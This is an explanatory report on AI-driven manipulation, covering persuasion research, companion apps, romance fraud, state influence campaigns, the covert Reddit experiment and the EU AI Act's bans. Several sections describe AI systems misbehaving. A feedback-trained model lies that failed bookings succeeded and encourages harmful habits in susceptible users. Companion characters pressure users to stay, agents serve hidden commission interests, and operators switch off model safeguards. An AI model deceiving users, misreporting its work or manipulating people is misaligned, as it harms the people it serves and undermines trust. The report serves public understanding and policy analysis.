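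A difference of six people is weak evidence. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app itself. The employees chatted as part of their normal jobs and didn't have a scammer's months of practice. The experiment didn't test an agent without memory, so it can't show whether memory or attentiveness made the difference. It does show that an agent could keep up a believable friendship for a week.

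An operator can also exploit trust that somebody else has built. Anthropic describes a network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The network had an agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. The agent then held live conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. The network used about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological dossiers on dozens of people inside Iran.

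### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Developers often improve a model by training it on whatever earned a reward, such as a thumbs-up, a click or a sale. The training strengthens the behaviour that came before the reward, whether a good answer or a lie. A product can therefore become manipulative even if nobody at the company intended it.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained on user feedback can learn to deceive and manipulate users. The experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, while other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. In one setting, users asked for a flight or another booking, but the booking tool always failed and the users could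 not see this. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In one experiment in a setting that resembled therapy, only 2% of the users were set up to reward encouragement of harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. The descriptions hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or overdependent, which made them easy to recognise, but the effect persisted without this hint.

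Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 30 randomly chosen conversations has a 55% chance of seeing none that involve a susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test results but did little to reduce the harm. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot.

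The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful advice, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. When they tried to optimise for conversations of up to ten turns, the training became unstable and the model did not become noticeably more harmful. This leaves open whether training can produce a manipulative strategy that unfolds over weeks.

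Competition can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between pairs of texts, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. The table shows results from the training method that also used the audience's comments. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

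| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Unwanted content | Share of texts before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | Misrepresentation of the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen3 8B | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

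The models had instructions to stay truthful, but one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material, and another raised the stated death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Unwanted content increased in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou summarise.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look worse than its table does. It reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% increase in deception, but these figures come from different training methods. Although most of the absolute changes are small, they could still matter at scale. An increase of 0.32 percentage points in misleading pitches means 3,200 more per million.

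Both experiments used small models that are now old, so their rates are not estimates for the leading models of late 2026. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size, and it may not require training. Suppose the council told its agent only to reduce the number of complaints. If the agent tried many messages and kept those that preceded a deletion, it could arrive at the hint about troublesome tenants without anyone on the council having thought of it. This is conjecture, but the agent would need only trial and error and a record of the results.

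### Rehearsing on simulated people

An operator can also test messages before contacting anyone. A model could imitate Marta using her profile, and the agent could try 40 messages on the imitation and send her only the one that worked best. The other 39 would never reach anyone who might report them.

In *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, Chaudhary and Penn (2024) discuss such stand-ins for individuals and whole populations, which they call "silicon subjects" and "silicon societies". They argue that companies could combine these simulations with conversational systems to steer users within and across sessions. Their main precedent is Cicero, a Meta agent that plays the board game Diplomacy at a human level, negotiating with the other players in writing. Their argument is about what is possible, and the precedent differs from Marta's case because Diplomacy players know that everyone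 at the table is trying to outmanoeuvre them.

A rehearsal is more useful the better the simulation predicts real responses, and simulations can predict average responses well. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, the text from the trained Llama model won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% with the simulated audience. Chance could easily have moved a result based on 925 choices by a point or two, so the close match is partly luck. El and Zou also cite a study by Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects.

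Individuals are harder to predict. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the best model's predictions explained only about a fifth of the variation in belief change, and its predicted ratings were off by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale. Adding the participant's demographics and personality scores clearly helped only one of the four models tested. The models also had the full transcript, including the participant's messages. A rehearsal would probably do worse because it has to invent the person's replies. An operator could therefore use simulations to choose a message for the whole town, but could not rely on them to predict what Marta will do.

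### Companion apps

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character. Many earn money from subscriptions, advertisements or in-app purchases, so they profit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. The researchers ran this test 200 times on each of six apps.

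On five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon or claimed that they could not exist alone, and some described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation and focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies, so a companion app can work without such pressure.

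The audit can't show whether the other companies designed these replies. The pressure might instead be a by-product of training for engagement, or of characters that users created because they like clingy partners. The effect on the person is the same in each case, but the difference would matter to a regulator who had to prove intent.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average. When the companion instead said it wanted "to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Four other kinds of pressure kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Among people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many stayed only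 to be polite.

This did not require trust. In another experiment, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. But fifteen minutes is too short to form a real attachment, and appeals to guilt may well become stronger over months.

In a final experiment, people who read the coercive reply rated their intention to quit the app at 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell and 43 for the curiosity hook. People did recognise the hook as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. A company that tested replies for their effect on customer retention would therefore tend to drop the coercive ones and keep the hook, even if nobody there ever discussed manipulation.

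De Freitas and colleagues also point to earlier research on harms more serious than an extra minute in an app. A small share of users of companion chatbots disclose a mental health crisis, and the chatbots often respond inadequately or even harmfully. When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reacted as if they were grieving, so a company can hurt people who depend on its product by changing it.

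AI companions also have benefits. In earlier work by De Freitas and other colleagues, conversations with one relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. But people also feel heard by a manipulator. In the week-long WhatsApp experiment, which simulated a scam, one volunteer praised the agent as a very good listener who made him feel understood, and another called its company "almost addictive".

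Usage records don't show whether an app is supporting someone or making them dependent. Daily conversations could mean that the app is helping a lonely person or that it is replacing their friends, and lonely people may also be more likely to use such apps. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to an app at random and follow their lives outside it for months. Like these apps, a good coach who helps someone stop smoking remembers weak moments, writes first and repeats whatever worked. But the coach succeeds when the client no longer needs help, which is when a subscription business loses a customer.

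### Romance fraud

Criminals exploited attachment on an industrial scale before they had language models. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors forced to write the messages. The fraud has three stages. Workers contact large numbers of strangers, build trust with some of them over weeks or months, and hand those people to senior staff, who persuade them to put money into a fake investment platform. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages.

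The workers also rated their targets, though not necessarily with numbers. In the first few conversations, they had to find out a person's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. Their team then looked for money, loneliness and a trusting nature, and dropped people who rarely replied or kept expressing doubts. Williams and colleagues' model learned to sort people in the same way by itself. The scammers do it because building trust takes a lot of work.

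AI lowers that expense, so there is less reason to drop anyone. All 34 insiders the team asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None reported a compound that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model, and the bosses wanted experienced people to handle the money.

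By April 2026, another business had automated much more of the conversation. Anthropic found that a Chinese studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters on over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, the characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. Users, mainly in the United States, paid for further messages with coins they bought in the app.

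The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI characters, to make video calls and do other things that would convince doubtful users. Its software moved each conversation through fixed stages and recorded which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Some users told the characters about serious illness or acute distress. In some of these exchanges, the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, but the model kept answering in character. Anthropic does not say how much money people lost, and it describes no fake investments. The case shows that criminals can automate intimacy, but it does not show that AI can carry out an entire investment fraud.

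Simulations suggest that more capable models are more effective at fraud. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) placed ten fraudulent agents among 100 simulated users of a social network. The share of users who lost money ranged from 2% with several weaker models to 41% with DeepSeek-R1. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in more of its private conversations than DeepSeek-R1 (76.5% against 60.2%) but defrauded only 17% of users overall, so conversational skill was not the only factor. Qwen 2.5 32B played all the victims, so the percentages depend on how gullible that model is. They are better for comparing fraudsters than for predicting how many real people would lose money.

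### Recruiting informants in Syria

The clearest documented case of scoring combined with manipulation is Anthropic's account of a Chinese operator looking for informants in Syria. The operator wanted information about Uyghurs who had recently joined the new Syrian army, in units that the Chinese government calls terrorist. Software not connected to Claude copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then matched accounts across platforms, looked for weaknesses such as financial stress and separation from family in people who might have access to the units, and scored how approachable those people seemed.

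The operator contacted people over several days and offered them payment for reports. Claude translated their replies as they arrived and advised on the next message. Acting as an Arabic-speaking expert, it also checked the dialect and military vocabulary in the operator's deceptive messages and whether the messages suited the target's psychology.

Residents with low scores in a Chinese city scheme can lose a discount. In Syria, someone hiding their purpose approached people with high scores, who had no way of knowing that a score existed. Signs of financial stress in a person's profile made them a promising candidate and also indicated what to offer them. The operator could have used a person's relatives in Xinjiang as the basis for a threat, which would be coercion rather than manipulation. Anthropic notes that only someone working with China's domestic security services could carry out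 such a threat, and it does not report that the operator made one.

Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to inform, or say whether people with high scores were easier to approach. It believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating fake identities on a large scale. A person directed the operation throughout, so Claude was not acting as an autonomous agent.

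### Whose interest a personal agent serves

A personal agent shops, books travel and answers email for its user. This requires access to her accounts, which gives it a better profile of her than any stranger could compile. The agent may also serve interests other than hers, because its maker can take commissions from sellers or sell advertising. Chaudhary and Penn point out that Microsoft was already promising "new value for advertisers" when it put a language model into its Bing search engine in 2023.

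In an invented example, Jana, the resident who is bad at paying her bills, asks her agent to find a washing machine. Twelve models would suit her, but the agent's maker earns a 5% commission on sales at one shop, so the agent shows her three machines from that shop. It says nothing false about them. Because her email shows that she is short of money, the agent also recommends an instalment plan with a high fee. An ordinary shopping site could also put paid results first, but Jana would still see a list there, whereas the agent shows her only the machines it has selected.

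Researchers have shown that models will serve a hidden interest if given one. The AI broker that steered customers to a poor fund did so, as did some of the assistants that Shen and colleagues tested. But the researchers planted those interests themselves, so the experiments are evidence that a maker could do the same, not that any agent on the market is doing it.

An agent can also have a conflict of interest when no seller is paying it. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment lied about failed bookings because lying earned better ratings. An agent that acts for a user has many chances to hide failures like this, because the user often sees only its report and not the work.

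Some hidden steering might be good for the user, but Shen and colleagues observe that steering meant to benefit people can still be paternalistic. An agent that leaves the expensive instalment plan off the list protects Jana's money but also makes the decision for her. If it shows her the plan and explains the fee, it can protect her without hiding anything.

A maker or regulator could test whether commissions influence an agent's choices by giving it the same task a thousand times, half of them with a commission at stake, and comparing what it buys. Jana needs only one washing machine, so she has no other purchases to compare.

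## How many agents act together on public opinion

Marta heard from one fake neighbour. If the council's agent ran forty, they could thank the mayor, reply to one another's posts and complain about troublemakers until Marta believed that most of the town wanted the incinerator. Influence operations have faked crowds like this for years, using hired people or simple software. Agents make these crowds cheaper and allow every fake member to hold a conversation.

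### How a campaign divides the work

The operator sets a goal, such as fewer objections to the incinerator. A model plans the campaign by dividing the public into audiences and picking a theme for each, perhaps lower heating bills for pensioners. It invents personas for the accounts, each with a name, a face, a job and opinions. The accounts post, and reply when real people answer. The software measures which posts drew likes, views or replies and uses the results for the next round of posts.

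A scripted bot only published prepared text at set times or reposted anything with a certain hashtag. If Marta had asked it which street it lived on, it would have ignored her or repeated itself. An agent can name a street, remember the answer a week later and have a second account mention a barbecue there. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) explains that researchers and platforms used to recognise bot farms by their repetitive patterns, and that AI has made this method less reliable.

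One model can run a hundred accounts by playing each persona in turn, or many copies can play one each, and readers would see no difference. The copies can work towards the same goal without communicating. In the network linked to the People's Mojahedin, Anthropic found a shared agent platform on which each workspace kept memory files with banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. Because all the workspaces followed the same instructions, their output matched even if the people using them never spoke.

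### From a hundred personas to whole campaigns

In early 2025, a commercial operator was running more than 100 accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for clients in several countries. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post, depending on the client's political aims. Ignoring some posts is useful because an account that reacts to every mention of a subject soon looks automated. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. Nothing they posted went viral, but this was not necessarily a failure, because the operator was aiming for long-term engagement with moderate political views.

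Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy point to a more ambitious system. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the company seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A Lawfare podcast on the documents describes a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. Internal documents can exaggerate what a product does, so these are better evidence of what the company wanted than of what it achieved.

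Other operators automated publishing. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the articles. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real reporting, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The coordination became visible on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles on the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes.

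Anthropic suspects that one or more of the agency's customers had a stake in that conflict, but it could not identify them. Only 318 of the articles, less than 4%, were about Congo. The rest may have served other customers or made the sites look like real newspapers.

A single person can run a smaller version. In rural Bangladesh, a supporter of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Another script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. The operator wrote that the stories should be simple enough for "even village people" to understand. The operation automated production and involved very little conversation, so older bots could have done much of it if somebody had written the text.

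The Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri built a platform for Malaysia that used census data, election results and millions of voter records to target people in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with a focus on race, religion and royalty. The platform also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. Each account behaved normally for a while before joining a campaign, so that it would have a history if anyone checked.

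The customer could set how many artificial views a politician's posts should get, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. High view counts can influence people without any argument, because they make a post look popular. Anthropic could not confirm the figures on the platform's dashboard, which came from the operator's own tools, and the operator might have been exaggerating to its customers.

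In these cases, people still ran much of the operation. That changed in 2026, according to *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a *New York Times* investigation (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). American officials and security researchers told the reporters that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used Chinese open-weight models to run hundreds of agents. The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages. In most cases the operators had switched off the models' safeguards.

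The Iranian agents posed as ordinary Americans in large cities. They spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. Frenkel and colleagues report that nearly 80,000 people followed the agents' accounts. The officials traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to states, and the two Israeli ones to private companies.

An American official said that agents from IntelEye, one of those companies, had created thousands of accounts and used them to comment on the Israeli election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye's co-founder replied that the work was defensive research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). He said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 of them worked, and that the agents had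 little success. Posting on both sides would fit either a test or a campaign meant to inflame an argument. If IntelEye bought its accounts, its agents did not handle every stage of the work.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two cases from October 2026, a Russian operation called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one called "Bogus Bylines". The Russian group ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America whose leader, Mia Clark, was an AI-generated persona. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre hired local researchers, who apparently did honest work without knowing who employed them.

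During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group also released a fake audio clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government had to deny this. In Peru, the operatives said they had impersonated an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a local outlet to confirm that one such event took place. A Polish article about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering the country.

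AI did surprisingly little of this. According to NPR, the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. Some reports took credit for events the group had not caused. The Iranian operation relied more on AI, using it to write and polish articles under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen small and medium outlets published almost 100 of these articles, though few readers commented on them.

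### The covert experiment on Reddit

Threat reports rarely show what a fake account said to a particular person, or whether that person changed their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to find out between November 2024 and March 2025 by testing users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling them. People on the forum post an opinion, invite objections and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

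*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how models wrote 16 possible replies to a post, another model ranked them in a tournament, and a fake account posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were generic. For others, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. A third set came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that earned deltas. In the released data, 33 accounts posted 1,532 comments.

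In an unpublished draft, the Zurich team claimed that its comments changed minds three to six times as often as human comments did. That is a large effect for unpaid readers. But people come to this forum prepared to change their minds, and a delta shows only that they reported a change at the time. The comparison also favours the AI, because each of its comments was the best of 16 attempts, while many people on Reddit post their first draft.

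The experiment broke the forum's rule against undisclosed automation. None of its subjects had agreed to take part or to have a model guess their ethnicity. Some accounts used invented professions or traumatic experiences, and the team had instructed at least some agents to disregard the ethics of what they wrote. The team told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning.

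Velez and colleagues later tested hidden persuasion on people who had agreed to take part. One could argue that only secrecy shows how people behave when they don't expect a machine, and asking for consent may have made the study less realistic, but it let people refuse.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the tactics in the comments.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with the poster or correcting them | 93.3% |
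| Citing outside sources | 74.8% |
| Conceding a point or agreeing in part | 72.6% |
| Claiming personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referring to a social group or identity of the reader or others | 46.1% |
| Claiming an identity for the account itself | 42.9% |
| Relying on vivid cases to suggest that something is common | 43.8% |
| Claiming formal credentials | 3.9% |

The claims of personal experience are the clearest deception, because a language model has never been a teacher or an immigrant. If the labels are right, almost two thirds of the comments included such a claim. Citing outside sources is a legitimate way to argue if the sources exist and support the point, but this analysis did not check whether they do.

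Earlier studies of human comments on the forum found fewer appeals to authority and a more even balance between agreeing and disagreeing. Jaidka and Ahmed call the AI's pattern a signature, but the human comments came from other threads, so different topics may explain part of the difference. Two human raters checked the labels for mental shortcuts, such as the one for vivid cases, and mostly agreed with the model. The other labels were checked less. The study does not show which tactics earned deltas, so claims of experience could be common but ineffective.

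The Zurich accounts posted 1,532 comments across 1,515 threads, so a poster usually got a reply from only one account. The experiment therefore tested persuasion by accounts acting separately, and its results provide little evidence about what happens when several fake accounts agree with each other.

### How one fake contact can start a cascade

People often treat what others do as evidence of what is sensible or safe. Psychologists call this social proof. It produces a cascade when each person who acts gives the next one a reason to act.

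Suppose Jana has ten contacts and will sign a petition for the incinerator once three of them have signed. Two have. She likes the incinerator but would not be the third in her circle to say so. If one of her other contacts is a fake neighbour and the agent has him sign, Jana sees three signatures and adds her own. The agent has not argued with her at all. The number of fake signatures it needs is

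contacts who must act first − real contacts who have acted

or 3 − 2 = 1. If none of her real contacts had signed, it would have needed three.

Jana's signature is real, and it matters to the people who know her. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on one person's decision to join in. Suppose 100 residents can all see how many people have signed a petition. The first signs without waiting for anyone, the second waits for one signature, the third for two, and so on to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 sign. But if the second resident waits for two signatures instead of one, only the first resident signs, because everyone else is waiting for more signatures.

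A single fake signature brings the count to two, so the two residents who were waiting for two signatures now sign. The count is then four, which is enough for the next two, and so on until all 100 real residents have signed. Without the fake signature, 99 of them would not have signed.

The example is artificial because it needs a series of people who each wait for slightly more signatures than the last. If everyone except the first resident waited for at least ten signatures, one fake would achieve nothing and the agent would need nine. People also do not wait for a fixed number of signatures, and they care more about some contacts than others. But an agent with profiles and a record of who acted after whom could look for residents who seem to be one signature short. A fake account has to be among their contacts already, which is one reason to let accounts age before using them.

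Researchers have studied cascades more closely among AI agents than among people. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed agents in five networks of 18 to 42 members, copied from real Twitter connections. In each run, either one agent argued for a policy statement or two agents argued opposite sides of it. In each of ten rounds, the other agents read a limited feed and then posted, shared or stayed silent, after which the researchers measured their stance. The researchers completed 4,400 runs with four models from OpenAI and Google.

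With one persuader, between 69% and 83% of the agents in the four sparser networks moved clearly towards its position, depending on the model. In the densest network, where most members were connected to each other, only 22% to 52% did, possibly because agents there read many posts by others who had not moved. But with two rival persuaders, the densest network moved more towards the first persuader than the sparser ones did.

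With a single persuader, the agents' average opinion moved away from the view the model held before it read anything, but with two competing persuaders it ended close to that view. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) found that agents with no instructions to persuade also passed influence on, though this was weaker than direct contact with a persuader. The agents rarely mentioned in their posts that their stance had moved, so an observer reading only the posts would have missed much of the change.

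These results apply most directly to systems in which agents advise one another, such as a group of research assistants. They are weaker evidence about people in a town, because language models don't risk offending neighbours or losing a lease, and because the researchers set each agent's starting opinion by its distance from the persuader. Still, the comparison between one persuader and two suggests that a fake crowd's influence may depend heavily on nobody answering it, which is worth testing on people.

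### How far the campaigns reached

Most exposed campaigns seem to have persuaded very few people. Investigators compare them on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation's material spreads but does not measure whether anyone believed it.

| Category | How far the material spreads | Cases and who rated them |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenyan political posts (Anthropic) |
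| Two | Several platforms, but little or no pick-up by real communities | The 70 news sites, the Malaysian platform and the Mojahedin-linked network (Anthropic) |
| Three | Several platforms and several communities | Iranian state propaganda bodies, the Bangladeshi operation and a campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates (Anthropic) |
| Four | Established media | Radio Lengo Songo (Anthropic); the invented Iranian journalists (OpenAI) |
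| Five | Responses from prominent figures | The Russian front in Latin America (OpenAI) |
| Six | A policy response, violence or another concrete action | None of these cases |

Ratings used to be lower. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed scored above Two. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, explained the low scores to Michigan Public (2024) by saying that AI helps to produce and translate text, but an operator still has to get it in front of people in a credible way.

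The cases since then mostly support him. The largest real audiences in Anthropic's report came from state radio and television, which had audiences long before they used Claude. Some of these audiences were still small. One post that Claude helped write for the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova had about 2,000 views. OpenAI found that false stories in established media reached more people than networks of fake accounts did. The operation with the highest rating used a think tank, real employees and forged documents, while the Malaysian platform had 1,000 accounts and was rated Two.

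Using more agents does not necessarily have a proportionally larger effect on public opinion, because a thousand accounts that mostly talk to each other reach hardly anyone.

Follower counts can overstate reach. In an earlier case, OpenAI found an account with 17,000 followers that had probably belonged to someone else before the operators took it over, so most of those followers may never have chosen to read the operators' posts. The Iranian agents' 80,000 followers may also overstate their reach, and even real followers don't necessarily believe what an account posts.

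The ratings are also an imperfect measure of how many people an operation influenced. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. A single politician's reaction can raise an operation to Five. The Bolivian government's denial shows that officials took the rumour about the water seriously, but it doesn't show how many residents of La Paz acted on it.

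### What a low rating can miss

Investigators can rate only the campaigns they find, and clumsy campaigns are easier to find. The 70 news sites shared a server and published the same story within three minutes. In the Russian operation, which OpenAI gave its highest rating, the operators asked ChatGPT to write up their work for their bosses. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. OpenAI might never have discovered the operation if they had written the reports themselves.

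Disruption lowers the ratings too. Anthropic often sees an operation while someone is still building it, and it banned the agency behind the news sites before the sites had an audience. A rating of Two in such a case is little guide to how far the network would have reached a year later. Neither company can see campaigns that run on open-weight models, as the most autonomous ones in the *Times* investigation did. However, the officials who found those campaigns called them crude, and nobody can check claims of hidden success. Early disruption and limited visibility are good reasons to be uncertain about reach, but they are not evidence that large undetected campaigns are changing elections.

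DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether they influence public opinion. Finding out would require comparing people who saw a campaign with similar people who did not. The platforms hold the records of who saw each campaign, while model developers mainly see what the operators typed into the models.

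People can also encounter material without visiting the site that published it. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) warns that language models sometimes link to pages run by foreign influence operations. The French agency wrote its articles to improve its sites' ranking in search engines. If an AI assistant that searches the web cites one of these articles, someone who trusts the assistant can get an answer from a site that has no regular readers.

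The Soufan Center also argues that generated content is causing a crisis of trust. Users of r/ChangeMyView had reason to lose trust after the Zurich experiment, since any stranger who described a painful experience might have been a machine. A campaign can damage trust even if nobody accepts its message, and exposing the campaign may make the damage worse. In Marta's town, residents who learn about the forty false neighbours might begin to doubt the real ones, including those who agree with her. But the effect of influence operations is difficult to separate from everything else that makes people distrust what they read, and none of the ratings isolates it.

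Harassment is easier to identify because it has a victim. According to Anthropic, the operator who was recruiting informants in Syria also planned to have groups of accounts report Uyghur journalists abroad to the platforms. This tactic can work without persuading any readers, because enough false complaints may get a journalist's account suspended. The Malaysian platform produced dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. In the Mojahedin-linked operation, the fake activist sent a false news headline to more than 30 of the real man's contacts at once, some of whom were in a country where contact with the opposition can be dangerous.

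Other campaigns need to reach only a few officials. The operator linked to the United Arab Emirates ran about 300 social media accounts, but also copied the identity of a Swiss organisation and wrote testimony on Sudan for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech was meant to mention the Emirates. Anthropic's report says in its overview that the speakers delivered the testimony, but its description of the case does not confirm this. If they did, diplomats heard a government's position from witnesses who appeared independent, and a scale based on public spread would barely count this.

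## What European Union law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation and social scoring. Point (a) covers manipulation and deception, point (b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people, and point (c) covers social scoring. The bans apply to anyone who sells, puts into service or uses an AI system in the EU, and to operators elsewhere whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. Each ban has several conditions and applies only to systems that meet all of them.

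The Act's wording is vague in places, so its interpretation depends heavily on the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which give examples of what is and isn't prohibited. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still refers readers to the February 2025 guidelines, but notes that they do not cover the prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images that an amendment added from 2 December 2026.

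### Manipulation and deception

Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions.

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
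4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to the person, someone else or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, for example through images that flash by too quickly to notice. The Act's ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so it is not limited to hidden influence, which is how some philosophers define manipulation.

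Manipulation can be prohibited even if nobody intended it. The European Commission says the ban covers systems that learn manipulative techniques because these earn rewards in training, which is how the booking assistant tested by Williams and colleagues learned to lie. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the company behind the system has taken appropriate precautions.

The third condition excludes minor influence. As in consumer law, an authority asks how an average member of the targeted group would react, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. An average is of little use when an agent writes each message for one reader, so the authority may also consider how the system affects a specific person.

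In most borderline cases, the question is whether the harm is significant enough to meet the fourth condition. The main kinds of harm are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Whether a harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A chatbot that encourages suicide clearly meets the condition, while one that causes only temporary discomfort does not.

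The false neighbour's message to Marta probably meets the first three conditions, because the agent deceived her and she deleted four complaints that she would otherwise have left online. But having less say in local politics is hard to describe as physical, psychological or financial harm. Unless the fear of losing her flat made her ill, point (a) probably would not prohibit the message, even though it is plainly manipulative.

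The message would break a weaker rule, Article 50, which requires providers to design their systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Commission adopted its final guidelines on the Act's transparency duties in July 2026.

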